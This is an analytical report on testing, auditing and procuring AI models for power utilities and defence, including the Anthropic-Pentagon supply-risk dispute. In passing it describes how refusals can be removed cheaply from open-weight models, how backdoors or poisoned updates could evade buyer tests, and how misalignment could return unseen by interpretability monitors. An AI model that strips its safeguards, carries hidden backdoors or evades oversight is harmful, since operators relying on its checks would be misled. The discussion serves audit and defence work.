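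A better score would still be weak evidence for a safety claim. A model that answered all 2,100 questions correctly would only have shown that its error rate on similar questions is below about one in 700. The mix of questions also isn't an operational profile, because EPRI deliberately gives hard questions more weight. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,371 questions on running a grid, of which 333 concern black start, the procedure for restarting a grid after a total blackout. Testing a model on black start makes sense, but operators rarely have to do one, so an average over the whole set doesn't estimate how often the model would be wrong in a normal week.

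EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with drafting, summaries and similar work, where errors are easy to notice and do little damage, and to have engineers review anything that affects safety or compliance. Utilities that prefer open-weight models for security should also test those models on the kinds of questions they plan to ask.

### Tests for things the job does not involve

Accuracy tests are enough for a surrogate model that calculates voltages from grid data. A general model needs more tests because it can do things the operator doesn't want. Testers have to find out whether it gives dangerous help, whether users can persuade it to ignore its restrictions and, if it can operate other software, what it does with that access.

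A test with only a hundred or so harmful requests can't establish that a model's unsafe rate is very low. Djuhera and colleagues used 125 harmful requests about phone networks. By the 3/n rule, a model that refused every one would have shown an unsafe rate below 2.4% on requests of that kind, but the test wouldn't cover the cleverer prompts an attacker might write. To show an unsafe rate below one in 1,000 for each of ten kinds of misuse, an operator would need about 30,000 requests in total, and a person or program to judge the answers.

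Dangerous skills are harder to rule out, because a model that has them may still fail a test if the testers prompt it badly. To address this, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might before testing it. Such work needs specialists and unusual data. For hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of making the data and tests at more than $200,000, which few utilities would pay to check a maintenance assistant.

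Agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, multiply the number of situations to test. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 61% of 50-step tasks without an error, if the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them. The order of actions also matters, and 20 possible commands can form 3.2 million sequences of five. Each trial has to be a complete task in a simulated plant, so a claim of fewer than one failed task in 1,000 requires 3,000 full simulations without a failure.

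Narrowness reduces testing the most here, because a network that outputs only a list of voltages needs none of these tests. It reduces testing less for a domain model that writes text, since that model may still give harmful answers about its own sector.

### Starting again after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. Fixing one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without trouble. Further gains in reliability also take increasing amounts of testing. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached by the 40th failure, and 70 times the average it had reached by the 130th.

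A model needs more retesting after retraining than ordinary software does after a repair. A programmer can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of a program, but further training can change behaviour anywhere in a model. Training the telecom models on harmless questions, for example, weakened their refusals. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts at zero with every update, so a supplier that updated a model monthly would need 360,000 clean trials a year to keep claiming a failure rate of one in 10,000.

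That may be practical for a small numerical model. Lee and colleagues trained their largest version in six hours on one consumer graphics card, and a program judged each simulated run. An operator could repeat the whole process overnight or over a weekend, depending on the simulator's speed. If people had to mark the answers at five minutes each, the same 360,000 trials would take 30,000 hours. Most operators would instead rerun a fixed set of questions, which can reveal that something has got worse. But once developers have used that set to correct the model, it is no longer a fair sample of the questions the model will face in use.

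Domain models also need retesting because the plant changes. When a utility builds a line, a surrogate receives inputs that the old tests didn't cover, even though its weights are the same. A general model that answers questions about relay manuals is less affected, as long as the operator keeps the document store up to date.

### Who pays, and what the operator can reuse

A large developer can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, while a utility that commissions its own domain model bears the whole cost. To take invented figures, $10 million spent on evaluating a general model for 10,000 organisations comes to $1,000 each, compared with $200,000 for a utility that tests its own model. This difference favours general models in the areas where they need the most testing, such as dangerous skills and resistance to misuse. Several utilities could share a domain model, but each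 would still have to test it on its own grid.

The shared results cover only part of what an operator runs. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that testing a general model alone misses what happens when other components act on its inputs and outputs. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his recent messages about deadlines, and a separate classifier labels the case a crisis. The language model then writes a suitable reply to a crisis, so a test of that model alone would have found nothing wrong, but the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress.

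A plant assistant has the same structure, with a search program, a store of manuals, instructions from the vendor and perhaps a filter on the answers. Neumann and Singh add that different companies often control these parts and none of them can see the whole system. The operator can rely on the developer's tests for what the model knows and how it responds to common attacks, but has to run its own tests on the assembled system.

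An adapted model is in the worst position for testing. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's safety results may no longer apply, and the operator has to repeat some of those tests as well as run its own. A utility that leaves the general model unchanged and adds retrieval can rely on more of the shared evaluation.

An operator can also test a general model as a narrow component by restricting how people use it. A utility might want to sort maintenance jobs by urgency, for example. Staff fill in a form with the type of equipment, the alarm code, the running hours and the date of the last inspection, and a small program accepts only one of five labels from the model. Past jobs supply the operational profile, and engineers have already recorded how urgent each one turned out to be. The 3/n rule applies as it would to a small classifier, because the calculation uses only inputs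 and outputs, whatever else the model can do. At two seconds a trial, 30,000 trials take about 17 hours. Most misuse tests also become unnecessary for people who can reach the model only through the form, because they can't get dangerous advice from five urgency labels.

This works only if the restrictions are enforced. The operator must freeze the weights and settings, which rules out a hosted model that its developer may change without notice. Nobody should be able to reach the model except through the form, so a maintenance login that accepts free text, for example, would break the restrictions. The form is the most likely weak point, because a box for "other comments" would let in any text, and past jobs would no longer represent what the model might receive.

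## What can an auditor inspect?

Tests show how a model behaves on the inputs someone tried. After an accident, an investigator also needs to know which version was running, who had changed it, what data it was trained on, and whether it was the version that passed the tests. Six kinds of record help answer these questions, and how many an operator can provide depends on how it obtained the model.

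| Record | Domain model built in house | Adapted from open weights | Fine-tuned through a vendor's service | General model used remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | All of it | The sector data, rarely the base's data | The sector data, rarely the base's data | What the developer publishes |
| Training record | All of it | The fine-tuning only | The operator's settings; the vendor keeps the rest | What the developer publishes |
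| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test results | The operator's own | The operator's own, plus the developer's for the base | The operator's own, plus the developer's for the base | The operator's own, plus the developer's |
| Change history | Every version | Every version since the download | What the vendor reports | What the developer reports |
| Incident log | The operator's own | The operator's own, plus public reports about the base | The operator's own; the vendor keeps other customers' reports | The operator's own; the developer keeps other customers' reports |

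The column for domain models applies when the team kept good records. A domain model that runs in its manufacturer's cloud, like the pump classifier, may come with almost none of those records.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate their hash, a short string of characters that changes if any weight changes. If the hash of the model in the plant matches the one in the test report, the two models are the same. The auditor can also run the model on the inputs logged before an accident and check whether it gives the same outputs. For a remote model, the auditor usually has only a version name and the vendor's assurances. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises auditors of model providers to check that all past audit results and model changes can be traced, with evidence. An operator that holds the weights can provide much of this evidence with a dated list of hashes and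 the reason for each change.

In principle, an auditor could learn more from a general model's incident logs than from a narrow model's, because a developer with millions of users sees far more failures than one utility does. However, the developer decides who may read about those failures.

### The data behind the base

An operator that adapts an open-weight model can document every manual it added but may know little about the model's original training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 to about 40 in a year, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Developers of open models did better on average, and IBM scored 95, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30. Meta's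 score fell by 29 points in a year, so an operator can't assume that the next version of its base model will come with as much information as the last.

A high score also doesn't mean that an auditor can read the data. One of the index's questions covers only the five largest sources for each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or collecting it from public sources.

A few fully open models narrow the gap. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus publish the code and the instructions for rebuilding its data. These datasets are too large for anyone to read, but an auditor can search them for a particular relay manual, or for a document that an attacker is known to have planted. The auditor can also check whether the training text included exam questions, which would inflate the model's score. Wan and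 colleagues found that no company adequately discloses this overlap.

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. The most direct check is to repeat the training, which is impractical for a large model but easy for some small ones. For example, an auditor could repeat the six hours of sector training behind Lee and colleagues' reactor controller, then run the original and the retrained copy through the simulator. The weights might not match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, but a large difference in behaviour would need an explanation. For a small domain model trained from scratch, this check covers everything the model learned.

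### Checking a vendor's fine-tuning

When a vendor does the fine-tuning on its own machines, the operator can't see whether the vendor used all the data, skipped steps to save money or altered the result. Mathematical proofs of the whole calculation exist but are very slow. For a model with 13 billion weights, they can add 15 minutes to producing a single token. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a spot check called AFTUNE. It relies on a protected part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter.

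The vendor first publishes a hash of the base model, and the operator keeps a hash of its own training data. During fine-tuning, the vendor's software divides the calculation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network and a few training steps. It stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends hashes of those numbers to the operator. After training, the operator picks some blocks, and an enclave repeats those calculations and compares the results. The vendor must send the hashes before it knows which blocks the operator will pick, so it can't change the record afterwards.

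If tampering affects k blocks and the operator checks a randomly chosen fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − π)^k.

The chance of catching a vendor depends heavily on k, the number of blocks its change disturbs. In calculations for Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048 training examples, a vendor that skipped half the training steps would disturb so many blocks that checking 5% of all blocks would catch it 99.3% of the time. A vendor that changed a tenth of the weights at one step could fit the change into a single block (k = 1), and an operator that checked half of all blocks would catch it only half the time. An operator that knows where to look can catch more while checking fewer blocks. If the vendor swapped a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks would catch it 35.9% of the time, but checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the network would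 catch it 97.8% of the time.

Recording the blocks made this model's training 18–36% longer and used 131–201 gigabytes of storage. The method can also check that an answer came from the agreed model, but only if the vendor calculates with 32-bit numbers. With a common 16-bit format, ordinary rounding differences can hide a deliberate change to the answer. An operator needs the vendor to build any of this into its service.

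A passed check is good evidence that the vendor ran the agreed training on the agreed data, starting from the published base. It doesn't test what the base had already learned. It also can't detect a bad document in the operator's own data, because that document was part of the data the vendor agreed to use.

### Tying a test result to a model

Someone could also test one model and install another, either fraudulently or by mistake. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this by running the whole test inside an enclave. The developer loads the encrypted model, the auditor loads the encrypted test, and neither can see the other's material. The enclave then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions to the score. If the model later runs in another enclave, each answer can carry a signed statement that it came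 from the model with that score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident, and a power company could do the same.

Their prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which have no graphics processors. It was slow and expensive.

| | In the enclave | On a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
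| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Suppose an operator wants 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, and each trial takes 200 tokens. One enclave would need about 38 days, compared with about eight hours on the graphics processor. The cost, about $350, is a smaller problem than the time. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times the normal cost.

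Accuracy was lower mainly because the model had to be compressed to fit. The system can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but an operator that runs the full model would be relying on a test of a slightly different one. Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the enclave.

Both techniques prove that someone followed a procedure correctly, but the resulting model can still be dangerous. Harmless telecom training weakened refusals in Djuhera and colleagues' models. An AFTUNE check of that training would have found no problem, because the calculation was correct. Likewise, a signed test score can be genuine even if the test was too small to show that unsafe answers are rare.

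### Auditors inside the developers

An operator that uses a general model could rely on independent auditors to inspect the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these auditors examine the whole company, including its security, unreleased models and decision-making, at one of four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What auditors see of the training | What they could still miss |
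|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about it | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Samples of the logs and parts of the data | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Years | The data and detailed logs | Sophisticated deception; weaknesses the whole industry shares |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The data, with logs that reveal any tampering | Little, if the design works: it aims to rule out serious deception |

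The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes levels 3 and 4 as technically out of reach as of January 2026. A power company using a level 1 audit would therefore have to rely on the developer's claims about the training data. The team that builds a domain model can show an auditor all of its data on the first day, while a frontier audit would not provide that access until level 3.

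Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. This would suit a plant well, since its operator could switch to manual work when told that an audit had lapsed.

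Developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions. Customers who read the report can therefore learn what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

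OpenAI chose four organisations for a similar programme, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors' access is very narrow. Von Arx says that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

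*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and includes no deadline for finishing an audit. Even a thorough audit would probably concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and plant operators would not learn from it whether the model gives correct advice about their cooling pumps.

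### Faults between the parts

An audit of the developer and an audit of the finished plant assistant could both miss the cause of a failure. Neumann and Singh criticize testing a model alone, and they extend that criticism to audits of whole applications, which usually examine the final output but not how the system produced it. Such an audit may detect a failure without finding its cause.

Suppose a manual allows staff to isolate pump A only while pump B is running. The search program splits the manual into short passages and retrieves the permission without the condition. The model summarises that passage accurately, and a filter for offensive content doesn't flag the answer. Each part has done what its own audit tested, but the answer permits a technician to isolate pump A even when pump B is stopped.

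Open weights would not have helped, because the model made no mistake. Neumann and Singh argue more generally that an operator can have an open model and still know little about the software other companies have built around it. They call for methods for tracing data from one component to the next. For a plant assistant, this means logging the question, the retrieved passages, the instructions in force, the model's raw answer and the filtered answer, each with the version of the program that produced it. Agents make this harder because they choose tools as they work, so the chain of components can differ between tasks.

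A domain language model with a document store has the same problem. A surrogate usually has fewer steps, from the sensors to the model to a checking program, and an engineer can compare the numbers from each step with the plant's records.

### Are small models easier to understand?

Access to a model's weights would be much more useful if an auditor could read them and see why the model gave an answer. Interpretability research gives limited support to the idea that small models are easier to read. Michaud and colleagues could only suggest how their parity networks worked, although they had designed the problem and the networks had just one or two hidden layers. They also pruned a billion-weight language model, and the results suggested that an auditor would be unlikely to find a skill in one place.

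How a model is trained may affect what an auditor can inspect more than the subject it covers. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit connected to few others. The researchers could find the small group of units that did a simple job, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code. But these models needed far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability, and an ordinary domain model doesn't have such sparse connections.

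Large general models are also partly interpretable. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced parts of the reasoning in one of the company's commercial models, though they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such findings can also mislead auditors. In the BLOCK-EM study, emergent misalignment returned after longer training, and an auditor who watched only the internal features the study had linked to it would have missed its return.

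A model with few inputs is easier to understand because an auditor can test it across its whole input range. The pump classifier has three inputs, so dividing the range of each into 100 steps gives a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can run quickly. The results show where "healthy" turns into "failing", and an engineer can look for places where more vibration makes the pump seem healthier. This test could miss a very small region between the steps, but the auditor doesn't need to interpret the weights or even have access to them, only permission to run the model a million times. With 20 inputs there would be 10^40 combinations, so the method won't work for a large grid surrogate, however narrow its job.

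### Access without specialists

Few utilities employ people who can learn much from inspecting a model's weights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the six-person team that Apollo is sending to OpenAI for four months, mainly to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Auditing a pump classifier takes far less work than this, but auditing a domain language model that gives operating advice might take a good part of it.

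The utility's own developers may be the only people who understand its domain model, but they are not independent enough to audit it. Anthropic asks that its evaluators be both expert and independent of the company. When a model is built by a small team, those two requirements can exclude everyone. An adapted model has an advantage here because many outside specialists already know the popular open-weight bases and can start with the operator's changes instead of learning an unfamiliar design.

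Full access is still valuable to an operator with no specialists, because it can give that access to outside auditors. Several utilities could share one team of auditors, or a regulator could send its own after an accident, and neither would need a vendor's permission. A customer of a remote service can't give auditors the weights. Some of the most useful checks also need little expertise. A plant engineer can compare two hashes, rerun last month's logged inputs and ask why a file in the training folder has no named source.

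## How do defence buyers choose?

The biggest military roll-outs of 2025 and 2026 used general models, and the fiercest argument was about who may limit what those models do. Armed forces can demand more access from a supplier than most power companies can, and they employ specialists who know how to use it, so they would probably favour narrow models if those were much easier to check.

### What the ministries buy

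The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gives its staff commercial general models through a portal called GenAI.mil. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users, and had 1.5 million daily users six months later (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About 3 million military and civilian workers now have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Articles in September reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) and about half a million heavy users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about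 half a million ‘power users’*).

The public evidence behind these approvals is mostly about security. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. Oliverio (2026) explains in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that staff may use it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Security tests look for ways that data could leak or an intruder could get in, so a model can pass them all and still give a mechanic the wrong torque for a helicopter bolt.

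The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's general model Claude, for national security work, including classified projects. The fullest public account of how it checked the model comes from a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it for operations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

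Claude Gov is closer to an adapted model than to a domain model, though the tailoring seems to concern refusals as much as knowledge. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Defence buyers use narrow models for other jobs. Since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has used image-recognition models to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. A compact model trained on one kind of signal suits this work, whatever view a buyer takes of its safety, because sensors produce pictures and sound and a drone's computer may be small and out of contact. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires rigorous verification and realistic operational tests, and senior officials must review some weapons.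 The directive classifies weapons by what they can do without an operator, so the same rule would apply to a general model in the same weapon.

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams assess ethical risks and plan testing across a system's whole life. How much work this takes depends on the risk of the intended use. Where a system could hurt someone, an older standard, Def Stan 00-056, also requires a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Narrow models are not exempt, but their developers should find this requirement easier to meet. A team can write a safety case more easily for a mine-detecting sonar than for a chatbot, because it can specify the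 conditions the sonar will face. The ministry has addressed secrecy through a separate purchase. In September 2025 Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to supply it with an air-gapped cloud that can run Google's AI tools.

France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI in January 2026. It gives the forces and some public research bodies access to Mistral's general models on infrastructure under French control. The ministry can also adapt the models with its own data, and its AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. The ministry stressed sovereignty in the announcement and set no public accuracy target. France bought general models from a supplier in its own jurisdiction, much as British companies hope to do with Lumen Sovereign.

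### An argument about two limits

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for some months when it began talks with Anthropic in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It asked the company to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, the company believed that AI allows practices existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the proposals came from what Anthropic knows about how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing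 how the department runs its operations.

Engineers would recognise the first limit as part of an operating envelope, since the manufacturer was stating a use for which its product was not ready. Under "all lawful uses", the law defines the envelope instead, although it does not describe what a model can do reliably. The second limit is harder to present as an engineering limit, because some of the reasons for it would presumably remain even if Claude made no mistakes.

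Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to comply. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

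The effects reached nuclear work the next day, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's AI. No test of the model could have predicted this interruption, which would not have affected an operator with its own copy of another model.

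### What the supplier could still change

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

The evidence in the California case did not support the fear that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Once the department or its contractor has a copy of Claude Gov, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down that copy, or see the prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so the two limits were only contractual promises. The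 government eventually said that live access was not its real concern, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might supply a subverted or "poisoned" new version.

Judge Rita Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own testing would miss this. Such tests could miss a backdoor in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The government said it distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers because it did not trust the company.

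A further reason for Michael's distrust was that an Anthropic executive, during an active military operation, had asked a contractor about Claude's use in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. In California, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

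### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had invoked two laws, and a different court heard the dispute over each. In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, two of the three judges at the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
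| Law | A 2010 rule for national security systems | A 2018 law on federal procurement |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
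| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The difference in wording explains part of the split. Judge Lin read the older law as aimed at covert acts, which would not include a company arguing openly about its terms. The D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean any skilful control, even without a bad motive. Anthropic qualified on that reading because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The majority added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower definition, but the two courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive.

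The majority's answer on access matters most for other buyers. Anthropic said it had no back door and no remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's conduct in each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". A frozen copy protects a buyer from sudden changes, but it becomes outdated, and only the supplier can train its successor. The judges had shown the same unease at the hearing in May, where Judge Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

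Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law targeted deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that Congress did not intend it to cover a contractor honestly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint for technology firms in general in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

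A buyer can have reason to avoid Anthropic even if the company is not hostile. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and turn down their business. His argument supports buying from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon may do. It gives much less support for banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Other agencies did not treat Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, the company's newest model at the time.

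Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same three judges or the full court. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the matter as open in mid-November, and the exclusion remains in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

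A narrow model would have avoided some of the quarrel, but not the problem of depending on a supplier. A ship classifier cannot read Americans' messages, and nobody trains it to refuse requests. But a targeting model is the obvious tool for lethal autonomous warfare, and its maker could forbid that use by contract, as Anthropic did. The buyer would also depend on the maker for new versions, since a classifier has to be retrained to recognise the enemy's new ships, just as a grid surrogate has to be retrained when a line is added. Judge Lin observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

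### Chinese models with open weights

Buyers can avoid that dependence by using open-weight models, but many of the strongest are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a paper on American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) presents the paper as a warning against repeating the experience with the Chinese company Huawei. Carriers bought Huawei's network equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

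The inquiry, which began in April, looked at three companies. None of them runs critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
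- Anysphere makes Cursor, whose Composer 2 model has a Moonshot base. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified it.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

The paper's 12 recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies and utilities to keep choosing the lower price unless something stops them. CNAS (2026), a report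 from a Washington think tank, argues that wide use of Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage even if Beijing never uses it.

The chairs warn that replacing these models could take months, and the Huawei comparison suggests years. But DoorDash told them that although replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A model behind an ordinary software interface is easier to replace than a radio on a tower. The comparison is stronger, however, because developers can rename a model and build it into other products, so an operator may not know it is there. The bill of materials addresses that problem directly, and it would be just as useful for tracing a flaw in an American base model.

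Some of the dangers described in the paper would remain after a ban. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The foreword also describes break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese testing tool with a DeepSeek model. Avoiding Chinese models doesn't protect a power company from a criminal who downloads one. Removing refusals is generally cheap for open-weight models, so an American open-weight programme would add more models with the same weakness.

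For an operator that runs such a model on its own machines, the remaining risk comes from how the model was trained. The paper cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An operator could test for that fault, but ordinary tests might miss others like it. Banning the model is a crude response to this uncertainty, but a reasonable one where a hidden fault could cut off a city's power.

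Price is the other difficulty. The inquiry behind the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) considered whether American buyers have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. In the ranking the chairs used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The result of gpt-oss-120B on the Los Alamos nuclear questions suggests that a model ranked tenth is good enough for some jobs.

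A strict rule on origin would also exclude some products sold as sovereign. If the ban covered derived models, an American federal contractor could not use Cosine's Lumen Outpost, because it is built on a Moonshot model.

### Safety, or control?

Little in this record suggests that defence buyers choose narrow models because they are safer. They use narrow models for sensing because these suit the task, the data and the hardware. For work with text, they buy general models and concentrate on where the model runs, who can see the data and what the contract allows. When Hegseth met Amodei in February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe, but objected that a supplier might hold a veto.

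The ways of supplying a model differ in how much of that veto they leave.

| Arrangement | Can the supplier change the copy in use? | Who trains the next version? | Who can remove its refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model on the developer's servers | Yes | The developer | The developer |
| Claude Gov on government systems | No | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | No | The developer, or the buyer by further training | Anyone with the weights |
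| Model that the buyer trained | No | The buyer | The buyer |

France's agreement probably falls between the second and third rows, since the ministry controls the machines and can adapt the models, but Mistral trains the next base model.

A buyer that moves down the table gives the supplier less leverage but also loses some protection. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, a live system that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the live system can only record scores, which Anthropic never sees. A contract that permits any lawful use removes the policy's remaining limits. With open weights, the buyer can also remove the model's trained refusals.

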